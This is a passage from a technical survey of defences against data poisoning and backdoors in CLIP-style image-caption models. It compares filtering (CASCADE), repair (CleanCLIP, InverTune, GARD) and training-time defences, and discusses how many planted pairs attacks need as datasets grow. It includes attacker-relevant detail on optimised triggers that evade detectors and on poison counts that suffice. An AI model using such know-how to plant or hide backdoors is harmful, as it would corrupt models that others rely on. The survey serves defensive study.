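Suppose the reference captions are about trucks and ε is 0.05. If "a sailing boat at dusk" scores higher than all 100 of them, p is 1/101, about 0.01, and CASCADE accepts it. If "a red truck outside a warehouse" scores 0.28 and 12 reference captions score at least that, p is 13/101, about 0.13, and CASCADE rejects it. The rejection would be wrong if the picture really showed a truck, so clean pairs about the attacker's target class are among the most likely false alarms.

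If a poisoned pair is interchangeable with the reference pairs, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 101 scores. The chance that p is at most ε is then no more than ε, which caps the share of poisoned pairs that the second stage accepts. This assumption, called exchangeability, holds only approximately in CASCADE, because the first stage picks the reference pairs for having the worst mismatch instead of drawing them at random. Chen and colleagues call the assumption idealised.

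Their evidence that exchangeability holds well enough is the purity of the reference set. In eight of the nine attacks, 92% to 98% of its 100 pairs were actually poisoned. The figures leave out the label-consistent attack, where captions are true and the reference set is most likely to go wrong. Even a pure reference set may not be exchangeable with the other poisoned pairs, because it contains the worst-matched ones, which could differ from the rest. This is less of a worry with template captions. If an attacker pairs random images with stock sentences about trucks, how badly a pair matches has little to do with its wording, and the second stage depends only on the wording.

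Even if the assumption holds, the cap has two other weaknesses. At ε = 0.05, it allows up to 5% of the planted pairs through. In CC3M at a poison rate of 0.5%, that is about 825 of 16,500, or 11 times the 75 pairs that sufficed in the CleanCLIP experiments. With 100 reference pairs, p can't be lower than 1/101, so even the strictest usable setting allows about 160 through. The cap also doesn't cover planted pairs that the first stage has already accepted as clean.

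The poison rate also matters. Chen and colleagues tested rates between 0.3% and 10%. If an attacker plants only 75 pairs, at least a quarter of the 100 reference pairs must be clean, and probably far more, because the placeholder images in CC3M match their captions as badly as planted pairs do. When Chen and colleagues filled 80% of a reference set with clean pairs, the AUC stayed above 87%. The ranking therefore tolerates clean pairs in the reference set, but the error cap is no longer justified when they are present.

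On CC3M at a poison rate of 0.5%, CASCADE had to discard 5.79% of the clean pairs on average to catch every planted one. It discarded 3% to 4% for most of the nine attacks, but 11.5% for the label-consistent attack and 15.4% for BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger so that triggered images lie near the target class. DAO had to discard 7.85% on average, but less than CASCADE did on BadNet and BadCLIP. These figures again assume a threshold chosen with knowledge of the poison. At the thresholds Chen and colleagues used in practice, CASCADE caught 98% to 100% of the planted pairs in five attacks, but in four of those it left roughly 150 to 290 planted pairs in the data.

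The figures for DAO should be read with some caution. A detector that catches every planted pair while discarding 2.06% of the clean ones must have an AUC of at least 97.9%, but the same table lists DAO's AUC as 95.3% for that attack. The entry for Blended has the same problem.

Models trained on the data that CASCADE accepted had an average attack success rate of 0.12%. However, Chen and colleagues appear to have fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP. They used a learning rate of 0.000001 for only ten epochs, and their models reached about 58% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, while CLIP models trained from scratch on CC3M reach 17% to 19%. The low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that the 150 or more poisoned pairs CASCADE missed would be harmless to a model trained from scratch.

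One of their ablations is also puzzling. BadCLIP succeeded 89% of the time with the first stage alone and 0.26% of the time with both stages. According to the pseudocode, the second stage only adds pairs to those already accepted, so any poison accepted in the first stage should remain. The extra clean data may have diluted it.

Chen and colleagues do not test their defence with poisoned pretrained encoders. An encoder that had learned the trigger would place a triggered deer near truck captions. The generated text would then describe a truck, as the planted caption does, and Δ would be small. An attacker can imitate this without touching the encoder, by optimising the trigger until a public CLIP model matches triggered images to the target class. When Chen and colleagues tried this and also varied the wording of the captions, the false positive rate at full detection rose to 11.4%. After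 filtering, the attacks succeeded between 8.5% and 11% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% without a defence.

### Repairing a poisoned model with clean pairs

*CleanCLIP* introduced the best-known repair. The developer fine-tunes the poisoned model for ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs, about 3% of the size of CC3M, with two losses added together:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{unimodal}}$$

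The unimodal term applies standard contrastive learning to the images and the captions separately. Both weights are 1 by default. The table gives attack success rates for models trained on CC3M with 1,500 planted pairs.

| Treatment | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% |
| Clean pairs, CLIP loss only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% |
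| Clean pairs, unimodal loss only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Clean pairs, both losses (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% |
| Both losses from scratch, on the poisoned data | 90.7% | 99.2% | 88.4% | 0.01% |

Fine-tuning on clean pairs with the CLIP loss leaves the backdoor almost intact. The trigger never appears in those pairs, so the model makes no errors that would change its response to the trigger. The unimodal loss changes how the image encoder represents pictures in general, which also removes its special response to the trigger. Used alone, however, this loss damages the link between images and captions, and zero-shot accuracy falls from about 19% to between 11% and 13%. Adding the CLIP loss preserves that link but leaves some of the backdoor.

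The embeddings show the same change. In the poisoned model, a photograph and its copy with the Blended trigger have a cosine similarity of 0.19. CleanCLIP raises the similarity to about 0.72, close to the 0.80 of a model trained without poisoned data.

The last row of the table shows why the same loss can't replace a defence during training. In repair, the model trains on pairs without the false association. In pretraining on poisoned data, every epoch includes the planted pairs, and the CLIP term rewards the model for matching them. Yang and colleagues found the same on 100,000 pairs from CC3M with 15 targeted pairs and 150 backdoored ones. Targeted poisoning succeeded 25% of the time with the CleanCLIP loss and 75% with plain CLIP, but the backdoor succeeded 49% of the time with both. The label-consistent attack is the exception in the table, perhaps because its captions are true, so the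 model can match them to the pictures with little use of the trigger.

Most of CleanCLIP's benefit comes from the clean data, which a developer has to obtain. A random sample of 100,000 pairs from a dataset with a poison rate of 0.05% would contain about 50 poisoned pairs, and checking the sample by eye at five seconds per pair would take about 140 hours. BadNet still succeeded 53% of the time after repair with 10,000 clean pairs and 50% of the time with 50,000. Blended and WaNet were easier to remove, with success rates of 5.9% and 0.2% after repair with 10,000 pairs. Clean pairs from other sources also work, since captioned images from MSCOCO or SBU Captions brought the average success rate below 10%, although BadNet still succeeded 29% of the time after repair with MSCOCO.

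CleanCLIP also repaired a model of realistic quality, OpenAI's published ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million pairs. CleanCLIP first planted a BadNet backdoor by fine-tuning the model on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The attack then succeeded 94.6% of the time, and repair with 250,000 clean pairs reduced this to 17%. Because the backdoor was planted in a short round of fine-tuning, this result is weaker evidence that the repair would work on one learned over a full training run on 400 million pairs.

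A developer who only needs an image classifier can fine-tune the image encoder on labelled pictures instead. Doing this with 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, 50 per class, cut the success rate of all four attacks to below 0.2% and gave about 41% accuracy on ImageNet. The resulting classifier works only for a fixed list of labels, so it loses the free choice of text prompts that makes CLIP useful.

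### Newer triggers and newer repairs

CleanCLIP does badly against optimised triggers. When Chen and colleagues reran it against their nine attacks, the average attack success rate was 20%, but BadCLIP succeeded 90% of the time. With InverTune, a repair method from 2026, the average was 0.46%. InverTune uses artificial disturbances to infer which class the attacker chose, reconstructs an approximation of the trigger and then trains the model to ignore it.

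InverTune depends on guessing the target class correctly. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *GARD* that it picks the wrong class for BadVision, an attack whose faint trigger covers the whole image, and that the repair then fails. Their own method works without trying to identify the target or the trigger. For each clean image, GARD computes two disturbed versions, one with a faint change to every pixel and one with a small square patch pasted in, and adjusts both to move the image's embedding as far as possible from its original position. It then trains the model to bring the disturbed embeddings back to that position, while the CLIP loss on clean pairs keeps images matched to their captions.

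The idea rests on an experiment by Wang and colleagues with two backdoored models and 256 clean images. They measured how much a faint change or a patch raised the probability of the attacker's class, compared with a random disturbance of the same kind. For BadVision, the faint change raised it by 30.6 percentage points and the patch by 0.03. For BadCLIP, whose trigger is a patch, the patch raised it by 3.4 points and the faint change by 0.1. A rough imitation of the trigger's shape was enough to expose the weakness in BadCLIP. The test patch was four times the area of the real trigger and sat in the centre instead of the corner, but the attacker's class still gained more probability than any of the other 999.

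Using 20,000 ImageNet images, GARD reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in all 12 combinations of six attacks and two image encoders. CleanCLIP, InverTune and two other repairs each failed on at least one attack. GARD trains on whole-image changes and square patches, so other kinds of trigger, such as WaNet's image warping, would be a harder test. The six attacks did not include WaNet.

CleanCLIP's repair may also depend on the starting model. The models it repaired had been trained with the ordinary CLIP loss, so the unimodal loss was new to them. A model trained on poisoned data with unimodal terms can keep its backdoor, as the last row of the CleanCLIP table shows for three of the four attacks, so applying the same loss again could achieve less. This is an inference rather than a measured result, but it gives reason to doubt that the repair would work as well on a model trained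 with RoCLIP's or SafeCLIP's extra losses.

### Choosing between filtering and repair

Filtering is the better choice for a developer who controls the data and has not started training. The developer can train any number of later models on the filtered dataset and combine it with the defences in the earlier sections. Huang and colleagues suggest treating the removed pairs as a risky set, as in SafeCLIP, instead of deleting them. If a trustworthy CLIP model is available, a detector such as CASCADE takes minutes to run. Otherwise, filtering requires a first training run.

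The choice is closer for a developer who has already trained a model and then begins to suspect the data. That model can serve as the first run in Huang and colleagues' method, so detection takes almost no extra compute, but retraining on the filtered data takes as much as the first run. Repair takes far less, since ten epochs on 100,000 pairs amount to a million training examples, about half a percent of the 192 million in the CleanCLIP pretraining runs. However, repair is less thorough. BadNet still worked about 10% of the time after CleanCLIP, whereas a comparable patch worked 0% of the time after retraining on filtered data.

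Targeted poisoning is another reason to filter rather than repair. The repair experiments above all tested backdoors, in which one trigger affects every image that carries it. A single misclassified photograph leaves no general pattern for GARD's disturbances to expose, and a sample of clean pairs is unlikely to contain anything resembling it.

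## What the defences cost in accuracy

RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP all limit what a model learns from its image-caption pairs, which could make it less accurate on ordinary images. On CC3M, SafeCLIP was about as accurate as undefended CLIP, while RoCLIP's average zero-shot accuracy was less than half of CLIP's. On CC1M, all three defences had higher linear-probe accuracy than CLIP, but the models in the published comparisons were trained for different numbers of epochs and with different augmentations, so the defences' actual effect on accuracy there is hard to determine.

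All three papers measure accuracy on the same ten image collections. Their ImageNet linear probes are trained on only 50 labelled images per class, which is one reason those figures are low.

### CC3M: averages and what they hide

The CC3M figures come from the SafeCLIP paper, in which Yang and colleagues trained all three models. They trained RoCLIP with caption matching in every second epoch (K = 2). The "Guessing" column gives the accuracy of picking a class at random. All figures are percentages.

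| Test set | Guessing | CLIP, zero-shot | RoCLIP, zero-shot | SafeCLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, linear probe | RoCLIP, linear probe | SafeCLIP, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training* | | *48 epochs* | *24 epochs, K = 2* | *48 epochs* | *48 epochs* | *24 epochs, K = 2* | *48 epochs* |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 19.4 | 5.8 | 18.2 | 33.2 | 21.8 | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 48.2 | 24.2 | 54.7 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 78.3 |
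| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 18.9 | 6.3 | 22.6 | 54.7 | 45.9 | 54.2 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 1.0 | 50.8 | 21.9 | 54.4 | 80.2 | 66.5 | 81.1 |
| Flowers-102 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 100 | 91.2 | 99.8 |
| Food-101 | 1.0 | 13.0 | 5.5 | 11.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 53.3 |
| DTD (textures) | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 58.4 | 53.5 | 62.9 |
| Pets (breeds) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 58.8 | 47.8 | 58.1 |
| Cars (models) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 21.3 |
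| Aircraft (models) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 28.5 | 23.3 | 26.9 |
| **Average** | | 17.6 | 7.9 | 18.6 | 56.5 | 48.2 | 57.0 |

On average, RoCLIP loses 9.7 points of zero-shot accuracy and 8.3 points with the linear probe. SafeCLIP gains 0.9 and 0.5.

The average over all ten test sets understates how much accuracy RoCLIP loses in zero-shot classification. On textures, pets, cars and aircraft, undefended CLIP does little better than guessing, so a defence can hardly lower its accuracy. On the other six, average accuracy falls from 27.8% with undefended CLIP to 11.8% with RoCLIP. On ImageNet, RoCLIP loses 70% of CLIP's accuracy.

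SafeCLIP's average zero-shot gain comes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101. On the other seven test sets, which include ImageNet, the one with by far the most classes, it loses 0.6 points on average. Its average linear-probe gain comes almost entirely from the texture set, where it is 4.5 points ahead. Over the other nine sets, the average gain is less than a tenth of a point. These results are consistent with SafeCLIP losing roughly no accuracy on this dataset, but they are weak evidence that it improves the model.

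The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so the drop from 19.4% to 18.2% is too large to come from the random choice of test images. It could still come from random variation between training runs, since models that start from different random weights differ in accuracy. Yang and colleagues report one figure per model with no measure of spread, so their results don't show how large this variation is.

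CLIP's linear probe scores 100% on Flowers-102, which also looks wrong because it gets a third of ImageNet right. Test images might have leaked into the probe's training set. Leaving out Flowers-102 hardly changes the average differences.

### RoCLIP's claim that it costs nothing

In the RoCLIP paper, Yang and colleagues reported that the method did not harm overall performance. Most of their later figures for CC3M strongly contradict this, but the two papers tested different versions of the method. The original claim rests on CC1M with K = 3, and the later experiments used K = 2.

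The next table gives the published CC1M accuracies in percent, with zero-shot followed by linear-probe in each cell. The rows for filtered data come from a test in the RoCLIP paper that dropped the pairs with the lowest similarity after one epoch.

| Method | Epochs and settings | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24 epochs, no augmentation | 9.6 / 22.2 | 34.9 / 70.5 | 7.3 / 45.8 | 10.4 / 48.8 |
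| CLIP, filtered data | 15.7% of clean pairs lost | – | 27.9 / 70.2 | 7.3 / 45.6 | – |
| CLIP, filtered data | 23.3% of clean pairs lost | – | 24.0 / 69.9 | 6.5 / 45.5 | – |
| RoCLIP | 24 epochs, K = 3 | 6.6 / 24.1 | 30.1 / 79.0 | 9.5 / 57.8 | 9.3 / 54.7 |
| RoCLIP | 24 epochs, K = 2 | – | 21.3 / 69.7 | 7.3 / 46.6 | – |
| SafeCLIP | probably 32 epochs | 9.9 / 24.5 | 39.7 / 71.9 | 10.4 / 47.3 | 11.7 / 51.3 |
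| SafeCLIP | 64 epochs | 12.6 / 28.7 | 43.1 / 75.0 | 14.4 / 50.6 | – |
| OTCCLIP | 32 epochs, K = 2 | 10.5 / 25.4 | 41.9 / 79.2 | 15.4 / 58.5 | 13.1 / 56.7 |

With K = 3, RoCLIP's linear-probe accuracy is higher than CLIP's on nine of the ten test sets, and 5.9 points higher on average across all ten. Its zero-shot accuracy is lower on seven of the ten. The zero-shot average falls by only a point, which Yang and colleagues call on par with CLIP, but accuracy on ImageNet, the hardest zero-shot test, drops by almost a third, from 9.6% to 6.6%. So even at K = 3, the claim of no loss does not hold for zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

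With K = 2, the linear-probe gains disappear, and zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 21.3%, compared with 34.9% for CLIP. Defending against strong attacks requires K = 2, so a developer can't have that protection with the accuracy of K = 3. Yang and colleagues list the same four accuracy figures for K = 2 at every poison rate from 0.005% to 1%, so they probably measured accuracy on only one model.

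It is unclear how much of RoCLIP's accuracy loss on CC3M comes from matching and how much from shorter training. On CC1M, where CLIP and RoCLIP both trained for 24 epochs, RoCLIP with K = 2 changed linear-probe accuracy by less than a point on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CC3M, where RoCLIP trained for half as long as CLIP, it lost 10.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.8 on CIFAR-100. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was also slightly lower than with K = 2 on CC1M (67.1% against 69.7%), despite three times as much data, so the CC3M run may understate the accuracy RoCLIP can reach.

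RoCLIP's shorter training is partly a drawback of the defence, because training it for longer to recover the accuracy would make it easier to poison. Comparing it at 24 epochs with a model trained for 48 is therefore reasonable for choosing a method, but a poor way to learn how caption matching affects a model.

The filtered rows show the same pattern as RoCLIP's. Dropping a sixth to a quarter of the clean pairs left linear-probe accuracy almost unchanged but lowered zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7 to 11 points. A defence that alters or removes pairs will usually reduce zero-shot accuracy more than linear-probe accuracy, because the linear probe does not depend on the link between images and texts. A paper that leads with its linear-probe results can therefore understate the loss in accuracy.

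### Augmentation explains much of the linear-probe gain

RoCLIP augments every image and caption, while the baseline CLIP model trains on the originals, so its gain over CLIP combines the effects of matching and augmentation. The ablation on 100,000 pairs separates them. The ablation's CIFAR-10 figures appeared earlier beside the attack results, and its CIFAR-100 figures follow the same pattern. The last row comes from the separate test of training from scratch with CleanCLIP's loss.

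| Training on 100,000 pairs | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no augmentation | 62.1% | 37.4% |
| CLIP with augmentation | 72.9% | 48.4% |
| Caption pool, no augmentation | 60.1% | 36.5% |
| RoCLIP (pool and augmentation) | 67.1% | 39.6% |
| CLIP loss with unimodal loss | 67.7% | 43.2% |

RoCLIP is more accurate than CLIP trained without augmentation, by 5.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100, but it trails CLIP trained with augmentation by 5.8 and 8.8 points. RoCLIP's pool lowers accuracy by one or two points without augmentation and by much more with it. Making the pool ten times larger recovers at most 1.5 points.

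Augmentation alone raised accuracy on the two probes by about 11 points each. On CC1M, RoCLIP with K = 3 beat CLIP by 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100, about the gain expected from augmentation if its effect carried over. It may not carry over fully, since augmentation helps most when a model sees a few examples many times. Yang and colleagues did not train CLIP with augmentation on CC1M, and their ablation doesn't include zero-shot accuracy, so it can't show whether augmentation would have improved CLIP's zero-shot accuracy too. They acknowledge that most of RoCLIP's improvement comes from augmentation.

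The same problem affects SafeCLIP, which also augments the pairs it trains with the CLIP loss. On CC3M, its linear probe accuracy is half a point higher than CLIP's. If augmentation alone would raise CLIP's accuracy by two or three points, then SafeCLIP's defence lowers accuracy by about two points. Comparing SafeCLIP with augmented CLIP would settle this and take little compute.

### How much of the data SafeCLIP trains with the CLIP loss

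SafeCLIP could lose accuracy because it applies the CLIP loss only to the safe set, which excludes most pairs at first. The pseudocode starts the epoch counter at 5, after the unimodal warm-up, so a 48-epoch run trains on the safe and risky sets for 44 epochs. On CC1M, the safe set grows by one percentage point per epoch during this phase, from 11.4% of the data to about 54%. A 64-epoch run has 60 such epochs and ends at about 70%.

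Yang and colleagues give a higher figure for the longer run, saying that the safe set includes 80% of the data by the end. To reach 80%, the set would have to grow by nearly 1.2 points per epoch or start at about 21%. The 80% may instead count every pair that was ever in the safe set, including those that later left it. The schedule in the released code should show which explanation is right and how much data a planned run will use.

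The final size also overstates the amount of CLIP training, because the set is small for most of the run. Over the 44 epochs on CC1M, the set holds 33% of the pairs on average, so the CLIP loss covers the equivalent of about 14 full passes through the data, compared with 48 in an ordinary run. On CC3M, the set starts at 17.8% of the pairs, which gives about 17 passes.

SafeCLIP comes surprisingly close to CLIP's accuracy on CC3M. It probably helps that the safe set contains the pairs whose captions best fit their images, that the unimodal loss keeps training both encoders on all the other pairs, and that plain CLIP seems to gain little after about 24 epochs.

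SafeCLIP still leaves about 39% of CC3M outside its safe set at the end of a 48-epoch run. These pairs have the lowest similarity and probably include many accurate captions about rare subjects. Their absence from the safe set could explain SafeCLIP's lower zero-shot accuracy on Food-101 and ImageNet, which have many specific class names, but nobody has checked which subjects these pairs cover.

Training SafeCLIP for longer, to 64 epochs, raised its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 9.9% to 12.6% and its linear-probe accuracy from 24.5% to 28.7%. Both measures improved by three to four points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Neither targeted poisoning nor BadNet succeeded at all in the 64-epoch run, so the extra epochs did not weaken SafeCLIP's protection against these two attacks, whereas longer training does weaken RoCLIP's.

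This run is less useful for comparing SafeCLIP with CLIP. Yang and colleagues' CLIP row has exactly the figures from the RoCLIP paper, where CLIP trained for 24 epochs without augmentation. Their row for the shorter SafeCLIP run likewise has the figures from the first version of the SafeCLIP paper, which used 32 epochs. SafeCLIP's lead of 3.0 points on ImageNet zero-shot and 6.5 with the linear probe is therefore probably over a model that trained for less than half as long. However, 64 epochs of SafeCLIP apply the CLIP loss to about as many pairs as 24 epochs of CLIP.

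### OTCCLIP's borrowed baselines

OTCCLIP has the highest average accuracies published for CC1M, at 13.1% zero-shot and 56.7% with the linear probe. Zhang and colleagues report 10.4% and 48.8% for CLIP, 9.3% and 54.7% for RoCLIP, and 11.7% and 51.3% for SafeCLIP.

The baselines appear to be copied. All 40 figures in the CLIP and RoCLIP rows equal those in the RoCLIP paper, to the last digit, and new training runs would not reproduce 40 figures exactly. The SafeCLIP row matches the first version of the SafeCLIP paper. The table therefore compares models from three different set-ups:

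- CLIP and RoCLIP trained for 24 epochs with batches of 512, and RoCLIP used K = 3.
- SafeCLIP trained for 32 epochs, with the simpler rule for choosing the safe set.
- OTCCLIP trained for 32 epochs with batches of 256 and K = 2, at a learning rate of 0.00005, a tenth of the one SafeCLIP uses.

The differences don't all favour OTCCLIP. Zhang and colleagues chose K = 2 to counter the poison, and RoCLIP would have looked much worse at K = 2 than in the K = 3 row they reported. But the CLIP row had eight fewer epochs than OTCCLIP and no augmentation. OTCCLIP's pseudocode has no augmentation step either, but its linear-probe results are within a point of RoCLIP's on six of the ten test sets, which would be odd if only RoCLIP had used augmentation.

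The averages again depend on a few test sets. About 93% of OTCCLIP's total zero-shot gain over CLIP comes from Caltech-101, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it gains 0.9 points. Zhang and colleagues state that OTCCLIP improves both measures on all ten test sets, but its zero-shot accuracy is lower than CLIP's on Food-101 (6.6% against 7.1%) and on cars. Its average linear-probe lead over RoCLIP falls from 2.1 points to 0.9 when Caltech-101 is excluded.

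Zhang and colleagues' own ablation is more reliable, because all its models share one set-up. Each cell gives zero-shot accuracy followed by linear-probe accuracy.

| Version of OTCCLIP | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.5 / 25.4 | 41.9 / 79.2 | 15.4 / 58.5 |
| Ordinary CLIP similarity for the matching | 8.6 / 23.2 | 36.5 / 75.0 | 11.3 / 55.9 |
| No inter-modality loss | 9.7 / 24.1 | 39.6 / 76.5 | 13.6 / 56.8 |
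| No intra-modality loss | 10.6 / 23.4 | 40.2 / 78.1 | 14.2 / 57.2 |
| No CLIP loss on the matched captions | 7.4 / 21.5 | 32.7 / 72.1 | 8.4 / 47.4 |

Matching by optimal transport improves every figure, by 1.9 points on ImageNet zero-shot and 5.4 on CIFAR-10. The two fine-grained losses add less. A test of different caption pool sizes gives a rough idea of how much such figures vary by chance. With pools of 1,024, 2,048 and 10,000 captions, zero-shot accuracy was 9.6%, 10.8% and 10.5% on ImageNet, and 41.5%, 40.1% and 41.9% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy shows no clear trend with pool size, so differences of a point or so between versions mean little. The gain from optimal transport on CIFAR-10 is much larger than that.

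The set-up also has a large effect on accuracy. The version in the second row of the ablation matches captions by ordinary similarity with K = 2, much as RoCLIP does, and reaches 36.5% zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10. RoCLIP reached 21.3% with the same K in its creators' experiments. The 15-point gap must come from the extra losses and differences in training, and it is nearly three times the 5.4 points that optimal transport adds.

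### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would train CLIP and every defence on the same poisoned pairs, with the same encoders and augmentations. Each method would get its own best learning rate, since a rate tuned for one can work poorly for another. The number of epochs is harder to choose, because RoCLIP becomes less safe with longer training and SafeCLIP needs longer training to use its data. One solution is to give every method the same computing time and report accuracy at several points during training.

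The accuracy and the attack success rate should also come from the same trained model, because a method's best accuracy and best protection can come from different settings, as they do for RoCLIP at different values of K. Training each model at least three times would show whether a one-point gap on ImageNet is real. None of the comparisons above meets all of these conditions. The CC3M table comes closest because one group trained all three models, but it lacks an augmented CLIP baseline, and the group trained RoCLIP for half the epochs.

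Even a perfect comparison at this scale would be between weak models. The best zero-shot ImageNet accuracy in these tests is 19.4%, for undefended CLIP trained on CC3M. OpenCLIP reached 32.7% with the same ResNet-50 image encoder on 15 million pairs from YFCC. The strongest models on OpenCLIP's public list reach 82–84%. One of them, at 84.4%, processed 44 billion examples during training, about 300 times as many as a 48-epoch run on CC3M. According to the page for OpenAI's *CLIP*, the original model matched a standard ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train the classifier.

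None of the three papers tests a defended model above 18.2% accuracy. A model that gets four in five ImageNet images wrong has learned mostly broad categories, such as dogs, aeroplanes and food. Replacing a caption about one breed of dog with a caption about another does little harm to such a model, because it can't tell the breeds apart. On the pets test, undefended CLIP trained on CC3M scored 3.3% zero-shot, where guessing gives 2.7%. A full-scale model can make such distinctions and learns many of them from specific captions, which caption matching replaces and a similarity filter may leave in the risky set. The defences could therefore reduce accuracy more at full scale than in these tables. They could also reduce it less, since a bigger caption pool contains closer matches and a bigger safe set covers more subjects.

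## What happens as the dataset grows

Researchers have tested RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP on at most 3 million pairs, whereas OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million. At CLIP's scale their protection could weaken, because an attacker may need only a fixed number of planted pairs regardless of how much clean data there is. The methods could also require too much computation, since some of their steps compare every image with a share of the dataset. Only SafeCLIP has a published test of protection at several dataset sizes, and the computation needed at web scale has to be estimated.

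### SafeCLIP's warm-up on 100,000 to 3 million pairs

Yang and colleagues ran SafeCLIP's warm-up on CC3M and on two smaller samples of it. They poisoned 0.05% of the pairs in each, using targeted attacks and BadNet backdoors, then measured the size of the safe set and how much poison it contained. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their results. As with the CC1M figure discussed earlier, it is unclear what the reported poison rates are percentages of, so the table gives both readings.

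| | 100,000 pairs | 1 million pairs | 3 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pairs at 0.05% | 50 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Safe set, share of the dataset | 6.25% | 11.38% | 17.79% |
| Poison rate in the safe set | 0.00176% | 0.000375% | 0.000606% |
| Surviving planted pairs, if the rate is a share of the safe set | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Surviving planted pairs, if it is a share of the whole dataset | 1.8 | 3.8 | 18.2 |

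The growing safe set should help accuracy, because SafeCLIP can apply the CLIP loss to a larger share of a large dataset from the start. The safe set probably grows because five epochs on 3 million pairs contain 30 times as many training steps as five epochs on 100,000, so the encoders are better by the time SafeCLIP sorts the pairs.

Yang and colleagues conclude from the poison rates that SafeCLIP can protect training on large datasets. The rate falls almost fivefold between 100,000 and 1 million pairs, but then rises by about 60% at 3 million. On either reading, the number of surviving pairs rises at both steps. It grows by a factor of five or eight, depending on the reading, when the data triples from 1 million to 3 million pairs. Three measurements without repeated runs can't show whether this is a trend.

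On the smaller reading, about three planted pairs survive on CC3M, the same number that gave Carlini and Terzis a 40% success rate against one image. The comparison is only suggestive, because the survivors are probably spread across several of the 16 target images. Three survivors would leave most targets with none, and 18 would leave each with about one. SafeCLIP also sorts the pairs again after every epoch, and no targeted attack succeeded in its full training run on CC3M. If an attacker aimed all 1,500 pairs at a single image, all the survivors would target that image, but this test did not cover that case.

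The warm-up's low-rate pass, which uses a hundredth of the usual learning rate, may not carry over to a much larger dataset because it moves the model further the more pairs there are. With batches of 512, a pass over CC3M takes about 5,900 batches and moves the weights very roughly as far as 59 batches at the usual rate. A pass over 400 million pairs would take 781,000 batches and have the effect of about 7,800 at the usual rate. That is more than a normal epoch on CC3M, and a normal epoch is enough to make poisoned pairs look clean. Using batches of 32,768 would reduce the effect to that of about 120 batches at the usual rate. A developer could also run the low-rate pass on a random few million pairs, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

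### Does an attack need a number of pairs or a share of them?

If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, poisoning 400 million pairs takes 133 times as many planted pairs as poisoning CC3M. If it needs a fixed number of planted pairs, adding clean data gives no protection, and a larger crawl gives the attacker more places to plant them.

Carlini and Terzis tested how dataset size affects backdoors. Training on more than 3 million pairs would have cost too much, so they shrank the dataset from 3 million pairs to as few as 50,000 while keeping the number of planted pairs fixed. With 300 planted pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong at every size, although the poison rate ranged from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million pairs and weakened at 2 million and 3 million. They measured strength by a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the similarity between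 two triggered images exceeds the similarity between two ordinary ones. Each result is an average over eight models.

Carlini and Terzis infer that once an attacker has planted enough pairs, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. Their data also fit a threshold that depends on the poisoned share of the dataset. The attack with 75 poisoned pairs began to weaken when the dataset had between 1 million and 2 million pairs, a poison rate of 0.0075% to 0.00375%. If the threshold were in that range, 300 poisoned pairs would keep working until the dataset reached 4 to 8 million pairs, but the experiment stopped at 3 million. The result shows that a backdoor can survive a 60-fold dilution, but not that it would survive unlimited dilution.

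Carlini and Terzis's results and the LAION-400M simulation, which replaced about 100 images per class, together cover three dataset sizes for targeted poisoning.

| Dataset | Planted pairs per target | Share of the data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, 3 million pairs | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| YFCC subset, 15 million pairs | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| LAION-400M, 400 million pairs | about 100 | 0.000025% | 60% |

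The results fit best with an attack needing more planted pairs as the dataset grows, but not proportionally more. Fifteen planted pairs worked half as often as three did in a smaller dataset, which suggests that the number of pairs isn't the only factor, although with 32 models on each dataset the gap could be chance. The planted share doesn't seem to be the only factor either, since the LAION attack had the highest success rate with a quarter of the others' share. The experiments differ in more than size, and none of them searched for the smallest number of pairs that works at 400 million.

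Most other studies of attacks on CLIP used one dataset size, so they can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of planted captions or on their share of the dataset. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, for example, targeted attacks on a million pairs from CC3M stopped improving at 35 planted captions per image, but that threshold could stay the same or rise in a larger dataset.

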